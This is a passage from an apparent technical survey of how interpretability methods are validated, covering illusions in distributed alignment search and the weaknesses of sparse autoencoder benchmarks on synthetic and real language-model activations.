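| Rotation | Rises roughly with the model's accuracy, and is close to 100% only at the end |

The model began to do the task around step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues suspect that training gradually produced a linear representation of the variable, which would make a high IIA with a rotation meaningful, but they say they can't justify this formally. IIA with a rotation was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may supply part of the solution.

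### Several algorithms in one small network

Restricting the map doesn't single out one algorithm either. In the small exclusive-or network described in the first section, Méloux and colleagues found matches for two different algorithms. All of these matches had an IIA of 100% and involved only groups of neurons, with no rotation. The median number of such matches rose from 8 to 3,700 in their wider networks. Fewer than 2% of the networks they trained had exactly one such match, and no network had just one circuit with just one interpretation.

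For another network trained on exclusive-or, they listed 56 formulas that compute the function and found that four could be aligned perfectly with the network. When they started from circuits, they found 59 that worked, which had 114,230 interpretations in total. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of these interpretations hardly differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 for one circuit, and these fall into six groups of four. The four interpretations in a group assign each neuron the same logical value on any given input, and differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs. For example, if one neuron means "not both" and another means "neither", the second is never true without the first, so a gate that computes "either of these" always gives the same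 result as one that copies the first. Swapping neuron values between inputs could create the missing combination and show which gate is right. But six interpretations would remain, and they assign different values to particular neurons.

### Effects through an inactive pathway

DAS looks for any subspace that changes the output in the right way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can find one that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to the output:

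(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The signal passes through h₃. The first neuron varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. The difference between the inputs comes from h₁, but the swap changes the output through h₂, a pathway that is inactive on every ordinary input.

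The same thing can happen in a language model. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small represents which of the two names in an IOI sentence comes first. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send this information to later heads, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. They ran DAS on that MLP and measured how far a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning no preference left and more than 100% meaning a preference for the wrong name.

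| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The disconnected part of the DAS direction is the component that the MLP's output weights map to zero. This MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space can't affect anything downstream. If the DAS direction carried a signal that the model uses, removing the disconnected part should make little difference, but it eliminated most of the effect. A similar test on the residual-stream direction lowered its effect only to 127.5%.

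According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argue in a published reply that the illusion may be an artefact of how one evaluates the subspace, and that it depends on the definition of causality. This argument has some merit. Makelov and colleagues point out that the MLP can equally be described as containing two subspaces that both carry the variable, with effects that normally cancel. In the copying network, rotating the hidden layer gives the supposedly illusory direction the role of h₃, so nothing in that example makes one description the true one. Makelov and colleagues prefer the inactive-pathway reading for language models because they expect nearly every MLP between two communicating components to contain such a direction, and it's implausible that the model stores the variable in all of them. Their reasoning seems right to the extent that this expectation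 holds.

### When the part beats the whole

In the table, both DAS directions have a larger effect than swapping everything at the same location. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. To a first approximation, swapping everything changes the output by w·Δ, while swapping only along a unit direction d changes it by

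(d·w)(d·Δ).

The effects of swapping along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of swapping everything. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the full swap only if the other directions combined have the opposite effect. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), swapping everything gives 1, but swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w gives 1.21. In the inactive-pathway illusion, as with w = (0, 1), swapping everything gives 0 but swapping along the halfway direction gives 0.5.

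DAS usually trains on cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect and so favours these in-between directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 language models and 90 tasks. When they applied DAS just before the output, its effect exceeded that of swapping the whole state on almost all tasks. Training DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, rather than to maximise the probability of the right answer, removed most of the excess.

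IIA can hide such an excess because it counts a swap as correct however far the output overshoots. An easy check is to compare the size of the effect with that of a whole-state swap. This would have flagged the MLP direction, but also the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful to the model's computation. An effect larger than that of a whole-state swap is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show that a direction is illusory.

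### What the remedies assume

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. If it doesn't, a low IIA may lead researchers to reject the right algorithm. The Othello model in the section on human labels stores "mine" and "yours" linearly but not black and white, so an algorithm stated in terms of colour would probably fail with a rotation even though the model tracks the board. Linear maps also allow some false matches. The MLP direction in GPT-2 Small was found with a linear map, and when Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random equality networks, it could raise the IIA once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, though not in small networks.

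A complexity penalty allows non-linear maps but gives simpler ones a better score. The reasoning is that a variable the network uses should be easier to extract than one the map has to compute. The Pythia-410M results are consistent with this, since simpler maps sufficed as training went on. But if a rotation scores 85% and an eight-layer map scores 100%, nobody has a principled way to decide whether the extra 15 points justify the extra complexity. Researchers who study probes argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

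Testing the map on new interventions assumes that the network encodes the variable in the same way for new inputs. The result depends heavily on how new those inputs are. The perfect scores on random language models came from test sentences that the map hadn't seen, but these could contain names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA was low. A lookup table would fail in this way, but a correct map might too if the network encodes different groups of names differently. Failure on new names therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm is wrong.

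Random-model controls work only if random weights don't already contain the variable in a form the map can use. If a random model scores 100%, as in the IOI experiment, the same score on a trained model isn't evidence that the trained model implements the algorithm. Scores can also fall below the random baseline after training, as they did for the two smallest Pythia models.

These checks are more useful together. If a linear map works on new names, fails on random models and has no larger effect than a whole-state swap, it is hard to explain as a lookup table or an inactive pathway. It could still fit more than one algorithm, as the exclusive-or networks show.

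One way to avoid this problem is to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make altered copies of each network by changing components outside its circuit. They check whether a copy's activations are closer to the original's than the other network's are. Their score, congruity, is near 1 when the copy is closer only about half the time, meaning the two networks are hard to tell apart, and 0 when the copy is always closer.

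They calibrated the score on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The method compares activations using linear transformations, so it also relies on an assumption about encoding. Using it on ordinary models requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, so it has the same problems as circuit discovery.

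According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also defend DAS with the pragmatic view from the first section, that several explanations can be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the model. The maps for random language models meet this standard on familiar names but might fail it on new ones. People can use the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small to push the model towards the wrong name, whichever pathway the effect takes. But if they concluded that the model gets the order of the names from this MLP, they would expect swapping the whole layer to have a similar effect, and that swap changed none of the answers.

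## Planted features in synthetic activations

Tests of circuits and algorithms start from a proposed explanation, but researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when they don't yet know what to look for, which makes the results harder to check. Board labels helped with Othello and chess, but only for properties that somebody had thought to list. Researchers can get a complete list of features by constructing the activations themselves. They add together directions they have chosen, in random combinations, and train an SAE on the sums.

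### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a layer has more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles and some have to overlap. This can work if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one input, because features that overlap then rarely interfere. Synthetic generators build this in:

h = Σᵢ sᵢfᵢ,

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i and sᵢ is its strength, which is usually zero. An SAE's reconstruction has the same form, ĥ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ. Ideally, each learned direction dⱼ is one of the fᵢ, and zⱼ is its strength.

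*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. Three features share two dimensions, with f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0, −1). If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the second and third mostly cancel, and h = (0.5, 0.2). Suppose an SAE has learned all three directions exactly. It projects h onto each one, replaces negative results with zero, and gets strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction, 0.5f₁ + 0.2f₂, equals h exactly, even though the strongest feature now appears weaker than the first and the third is missing.

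Cui and colleagues proved that, for a simplified SAE without biases or a sparsity penalty, the true directions minimise reconstruction error in layouts like this one. But they could guarantee the correct feature strengths only when features are so sparse that two hardly ever occur together. An SAE can therefore learn every direction correctly and still be wrong about which features are present.

### Measuring recovery

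The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²,

where E is an average over activations. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. The planted features don't appear in this formula, so researchers need other measures to tell whether an SAE has found them:

- Best cosine similarity is max over j of cos(fᵢ, dⱼ), the cosine between a planted feature and the nearest latent. Researchers often count a feature as recovered if this exceeds a threshold such as 0.8.
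- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total. With L latents and N features, MCC = (1/min(L, N)) Σ |cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)| over the pairs.
- The F1 of firing treats each latent as a detector for the feature nearest to it in direction, and averages the F1 scores over the latents.

Each of these measures can mislead when used alone. If two features are 60 degrees apart, a latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.87 with both, so it counts as recovering two features. One-to-one matching prevents this. F1 has a worse problem, because a dictionary made of 4,096 copies of one perfect detector would score 1. Uniqueness, which is the number of different features that the latents match divided by the number of latents, would be 1/4,096 for this dictionary.

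### A perfect reconstruction from the wrong features

Let a and b be features at right angles, each with length 1. For example, a could mean that a text mentions a dog, and b that it mentions a golden retriever, so b is present only when a is. Half the activations are a and half are a + b. The table compares the true dictionary with one with a separate latent for a + b.

| Score | {a, b} | {a, (a + b)/√2} |
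|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| Average number of active latents | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average total strength | 1.5 | 1.21 |
| Cosine of the second latent with b | 1 | 0.71 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.85 |
| Occurrences of a on which the first latent fires | 100% | 50% |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the wrong one is sparser. Training that rewards reconstruction and sparsity will therefore favor the wrong one, whether it penalizes the number of active latents or their total strength. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature. Someone who read the texts on which the first latent fires would conclude that it detects dogs, and might never notice that it does not fire on golden retrievers.

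Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that this can't happen if the features occur in every combination. No other dictionary that fits all the activations exactly can then have a lower maximum number of active latents, and a smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. The proof requires that the directions don't overlap too much. In the dog example, b never occurs without a, so the theorem doesn't apply, and one can rewrite any activation as

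s_a·a + s_b·b = (s_a + λs_b)·a + s_b·(b − λa).

Setting λ to −1 gives the absorbing dictionary. This works because a and b are equally strong in the example, so the first latent's strength is zero whenever b is present. Peng and colleagues assume that b is sometimes stronger than a. With λ = −1, the first latent's strength would then have to be negative, which SAEs don't allow, so only positive values of λ remain. With λ = 1, both latents fire on exactly the right inputs, but the second direction, b − a, still has a cosine of only 0.71 with b. A latent's cosine can therefore be the same whether the dictionary misses half the dogs or detects both features perfectly, and distinguishing these cases requires the F1 of firing.

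### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Many earlier synthetic tests had only about twice as many features as dimensions. Each feature was present with a probability of 0.00625, independently of the others, so an activation contained 20 on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the number of planted features and the average number present.

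They trained four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input. BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs also train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages the first latents to represent general features.

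BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% with the same data, dictionary size and sparsity, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

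Geometry helps explain how the other three could reconstruct so much of the activations while finding so few of the planted features. If we draw 3,200 random directions unrelated to the planted ones and keep the 20 closest to each activation, their cosines with the activation average about 0.28. The sum of these 20 directions, weighted by their cosines and suitably scaled, explains roughly 60% of the variance. An explained variance of 0.67 might pass for a reasonable reconstruction, but it is only slightly better than this random control.

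Korznikov and colleagues then made the feature frequencies uneven, as they seem to be in language models. The most common features occurred in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three per million. Each of the four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages count every feature equally, however often it occurs. If the recovered features were the most frequent ones, the top 8% would account for over half of all occurrences, and TopK's 43% for about 99%. That may be good enough for describing what a model usually represents, but it is much less reassuring for someone looking for a rare feature, such as one that signals a hidden behaviour.

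### A larger generator with structure

Korznikov and colleagues' features are independent, whereas real concepts tend to occur together and form hierarchies. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a generator with both properties. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with frequencies ranging from 0.05% to 40% of activations. To make an activation, the generator draws a random number for each feature and includes the feature if the number exceeds a threshold set by its frequency. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to appear together. The generator then enforces a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A child feature stays only if its parent is present, at most one of four siblings can be present, and a stronger parent makes its children stronger. On average, about 34 features remain per activation.

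The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the models have features. The documentation for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* gives the following results for SAEs with 25 active latents, which is roughly how many of the 4,096 most frequent features are present at once.

| SAE type | Explained variance | MCC | F1 of firing | Uniqueness |
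|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| BatchTopK | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Matryoshka | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Standard (penalty on total strength) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Someone who chose by explained variance would pick Matching Pursuit, which has the lowest F1. This type selects latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Explained variance fell for every other type. They conclude that Matching Pursuit's more flexible search lets it use chance overlaps between features to fit the activation without learning the features.

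Even the best dictionary, with all 4,096 latents matching true features and firing correctly, would reconstruct the activations imperfectly because the other 12,288 features would remain unexplained. An SAE can reduce this error by mixing several features into one latent, so training it to minimize reconstruction error works against recovering the true features. In line with this, stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for most SAE types and slightly lowered F1.

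Scores also depend on the number of active latents. When more are allowed, latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but fire more often when those features are absent. BatchTopK's F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.82 when the number falls from 25 to 20. At 20, its MCC is also slightly higher than Matryoshka's, though Matryoshka still has the best F1.

All five types did worse than supervised probes, which reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Newer SAEs have closed this gap. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Claude, left to work on the benchmark overnight, raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.95, then matched the probes within another day with occasional human input. Bart Bussmann gave Claude agents the same task and reports an F1 of 0.989. The agents' solution checks, for each active latent, whether removing it would make the reconstruction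 worse. This can beat the probes because it accounts for the other active latents, while a linear probe scores each feature separately.

Because the activations didn't change, these improvements support Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that the earlier SAEs failed because of their design and training. But the improvements came from optimising against a single generator, and some of the gain may depend on that generator's settings.

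Rankings of SAE types can also depend on how researchers train them. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four types on SynthSAEBench and measured the average best cosine. With a target of 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64 and BatchTopK 0.32. Matryoshka, which did best in the benchmark's own results, came last with 0.31. The two studies used different measures and training settings. For instance, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave Matryoshka an extra loss to revive latents that had stopped firing. They also didn't test TopK. A poor result for one version of an SAE type is therefore weak evidence against the type.

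### Do real activations resemble the generator?

The dog example refutes the claim that good reconstruction implies recovery, since its reconstruction is perfect but the features are not recovered. Matching Pursuit shows that trained SAEs can also reconstruct activations well without recovering the features.

A method's failure on planted features does not by itself show that it will fail on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, a lower-bound test because its activations are guaranteed to contain the linear features that SAEs look for. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder than theirs. But their setting may be unusually hard in one respect, the amount of interference between features. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value. With 20 features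 present, the interference in an absent feature's reading is therefore typically about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45, while a present feature has a reading of about 1. Among more than 3,000 absent features, dozens would have readings above 1 by chance, even for an SAE with exactly the right directions. In SynthSAEBench the interference is about 0.2, and hardly any absent feature would have a reading as high as a typical present one. Layers in language models are usually wider still, although nobody knows how many features are present in them at once. Failure on SynthSAEBench is therefore more worrying than failure in Korznikov and colleagues' setting.

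Success on synthetic activations is indirect evidence for a method, because it supports the method only if real activations resemble the synthetic ones. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that checking this requires knowing how features are distributed and represented in the trained network, which is what researchers are trying to find out.

SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in SAEs trained on language models, which is encouraging. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but their latents score well, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but their latents score poorly, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform almost the same. But generators with quite different features might produce the same patterns.

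Peng and colleagues more directly tested the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed features. They proved that if this is true, then under certain conditions larger SAEs should keep the most common features that smaller ones find, and add rarer ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors, Gemini-embedding-2 and Llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the directions along which the data vary most.

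Such stability is hard to explain if SAEs find arbitrary directions that reconstruct well. But Peng and colleagues counted any cosine of at least 0.7 as a match, so an absorbing latent like (a + b)/√2 would narrowly count as a match for b. SAEs of different sizes could also agree because they have the same biases.

Their results on hierarchies also suggest that absorption may partly come from forcing SAEs to be too sparse. As the SAEs grew, the best latent for the prefix "a" first got worse at detecting it, while more specific latents took over prefixes such as "ab", and then improved again. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest ones.

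The generators above assume that networks represent all their features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls this the strong version of the hypothesis and distinguishes it from a weak version, that networks represent some features this way. But language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) plants 48 shapes instead, including circles, spheres and rings. TopK SAEs best captured the space that a shape occupies at an intermediate sparsity. Even when they didn't capture it well, it was possible to recover the shape afterwards from what they had learned. Scoring each latent by its cosine with a planted direction would make no sense for features like these.

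TopK's success with equal frequencies may not carry over to real models either. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, fully trained TopK SAEs had little advantage over versions with some weights frozen at random values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the synthetic result was an artefact of the simple setting. They may be right, but they relied on scores that, by their own argument, can't show whether an SAE has learned real features.

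*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses planted features to test scores from a popular benchmark. It compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on SynthSAEBench with deliberately damaged ones and with an ideal dictionary that has the true directions and strengths.

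## Scores for features found in real language models

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers can't count how many of them an SAE has found. They rely on indirect scores instead, the most common of which are collected in SAEBench, a benchmark suite from 2025. Each score tests for something that a dictionary of true features should do well, but that some bad dictionaries also do well.

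### Describing latents in words

The automated interpretability score measures whether a written description of a latent predicts when it fires. The details vary between studies. Korznikov and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Pick 200 of the SAE's latents at random.
2. For each latent, show GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts on which it fires most strongly, and ask for a short description.
3. Collect 100 test texts, 50 on which the latent fires and 50 random ones on which it doesn't.
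4. Give the description to a separate GPT-4o-mini, the judge, and ask which test texts make the latent fire.

A latent's score is the judge's accuracy:

score = (1/M) Σₘ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ],

where M is the number of test texts, yₘ is 1 if the latent fires on text m and 0 otherwise, and ŷₘ is the judge's prediction. The SAE's score is the average over its latents. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, guessing scores 0.5. If only 4 of 14 texts activated the latent, a judge who always answered "no" would score 0.71, so scores from differently balanced tests aren't comparable.

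A dictionary passes if it is easy to describe when its latents fire. A dictionary with one latent for each word in the vocabulary would therefore pass. "Fires on the word 'papers'" would describe one of its latents perfectly, but the dictionary would contain no information about the network beyond its input text.

The score can also miss feature absorption, as in the previous section's example of a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on golden retrievers. Few random texts mention golden retrievers, so the judge is rarely given a text that shows the description is wrong.

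A high score isn't strong evidence that latents are useful either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their interpretability with how well their latents steered the models' output. Kendall's τ was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs. When they kept only the latents best suited to steering, the correlation disappeared.

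### Probing, ablating and editing

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, such as whether a text is in French. The evaluator finds the k latents that best separate positive from negative examples, trains a classifier on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy. The original version in SAEBench uses five datasets. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes the classifier more carefully. A dictionary can score well if, for each label, at least one of its many thousands of latents happens to correlate with that label, even if the remaining latents are meaningless. The score also doesn't depend on the latents' directions.

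Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a profession, but everyone with that profession in the training data is a man and everyone else is a woman. The probe can then rely on gender. The evaluator ablates the N latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on balanced data:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased)/(A_clean − A_biased).

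Here A_biased and A_ablated are the probe's accuracies before and after the ablation, and A_clean is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. If these are 0.60, 0.74 and 0.95, the SCR is 0.14/0.35 = 0.4. A dictionary passes if a few latents carry much of the gender signal and little of the profession signal, regardless of what its other latents represent.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a group of related classes, such as four professions, with a probe for each. For each profession, the evaluator ablates the N latents that its probe depends on most:

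TPP = average over professions of (accuracy lost by its own probe − average accuracy lost by the other three).

To score well, a dictionary needs N latents that together affect one profession more than the others. When N is 500, no single latent has to represent anything recognisable.

Causal editing applies the RAVEL test from the section on human labels to SAE latents. The evaluator trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from one entity to the other. Because the mask is fitted to the task, the dictionary only needs to split the activation finely enough that some combination of latents carries the target attribute. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5.

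In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin tested all of these scores on two broken copies of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder holds each latent's direction. One copy kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so each latent had another latent's direction. The other copy had random weights, with a threshold set so that about as many latents fired as in the original.

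| Score | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 5) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes (k = 5) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR (N = 10) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP (N = 10) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the dictionary as a description of the activations but doesn't affect the first three scores, because they use only the encoder. Random weights lower every score, but on sparse probing, where guessing would give about 0.5, the random latents kept roughly two thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The editing scores of 0.29 are worse than doing nothing, presumably because a bad reconstruction damages the activation before the edit. The TPP result is less clear than it looks because the trained SAE's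 score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, credit the idea to the 2018 saliency-map tests described in the first section, which compared maps from trained and randomised image classifiers. If SAEs trained on a random transformer score as well as SAEs trained on a real one, the score can't be evidence that the SAEs found something the transformer learned.

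They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without its original word vectors;
- the model at the start of training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's vector every time the word occurs.

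For the interpretability score, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents per sparse autoencoder and then judged whether highlighted words were the ones that made the latent fire. The noise version destroys the link between a word and its activation, so no description should work, and it scored near chance. The random transformers scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise version, and at 6.9 billion parameters their scores overlapped with the trained model's. The gap between trained and random models was wider at the smallest sizes, which fits an earlier study in which trained and random one-layer transformers were easy to tell apart. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random models.

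Poor SAEs can also get good interpretability scores. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with very small dictionaries and only four active latents. These reconstructed the activations noticeably worse than the standard SAEs but scored about as well on interpretability.

### What a random network preserves

The SAEs may have found real features, because a random transformer still contains information about its input. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z holds the strengths of a few active features and D holds their directions. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse combination of features in new directions. An SAE could find those features without the network having learned anything. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with a non-linear step could also make their inputs look sparser, but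 they don't know how much each effect contributes to the results on transformers.

The latents themselves support this reply. In one model at the start of training, a layer 12 latent fired on the word "trainers", and a layer 4 latent fired on "papers". In a randomised model, another latent fired on the letters "lat", both in a web address for the Los Angeles Times and inside "superlativeness". To measure how specific latents are to single tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated an entropy:

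H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ,

where pᵥ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token v, across the texts that activate it most. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model also had some latents with both high entropy and high interpretability scores, which suggests that they responded to a meaning that different words share.

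So training does change what SAEs find, but the change doesn't show up in average interpretability scores. Its absence there could be partly specific to language. On chess and Othello, SAEs trained on random networks did much worse than SAEs trained on real ones. Those scores measured properties of the board, which a latent tied to a single move can't capture.

Another reply is that the scoring procedure partly explains the result. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter attributes this view to Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who reportedly accepted the result itself. This account is second-hand, but there is an independent reason to suspect the procedure, since a low score doesn't show whether the latent is obscure or its description is bad.

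Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, propose a test that doesn't use descriptions of latents. They show a judge four texts on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, with words highlighted in each, and ask for the odd one out. Guessing would score 20%. On 56 latents from a small language model, Paulo and Belrose averaged 65%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on individual latents correlated with theirs at 0.84. Omitting the description removes one source of error, but latents that fire on a single word would still pass. If "papers" is highlighted in four texts and another word in the fifth, the judge can find the odd one out whether or not the transformer was trained.

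### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained transformer and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. One version fixes the decoder at random directions. Another fixes the encoder's weights at random values, so the encoder can learn only its thresholds. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

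They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing (k = 1) | Probing (k = 5) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
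| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. The frozen decoder in the table isn't entirely random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to follow the overall spread of real activations. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match trained SAEs, but the differences are small given that one side is learned and the other has largely random parts.

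Some of the close results on editing aren't informative, because even the fully trained SAEs could hardly do the task. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, they scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely above an edit that does nothing. The frozen versions scored 0.48 to 0.52.

Training can also change the soft-frozen decoder more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u can be any direction at right angles to r. If training makes u a true feature, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The latent could therefore have learned a lot during training and still not count as a recovered feature at the usual threshold of 0.8.

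Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which shrinks the learned part from 0.6 to 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, which they take as evidence that the score depends little on what the SAE learns. But with uniformly random directions held fixed, the score was 0.56. Allowing the directions to move by 18 degrees recovered about three quarters of the gap to the fully trained SAE, so a little learning in the decoder seems to matter a lot for editing.

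Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents fire, as Chanin's shuffled SAE shows. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when its latents should fire, so the frozen encoder is the better control for these scores. It reached 0.64 on probing with one latent, or about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Random firing patterns therefore produce a substantial part of the probing score, but they score far below a trained SAE on interpretability.

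### Noise, training and planted features

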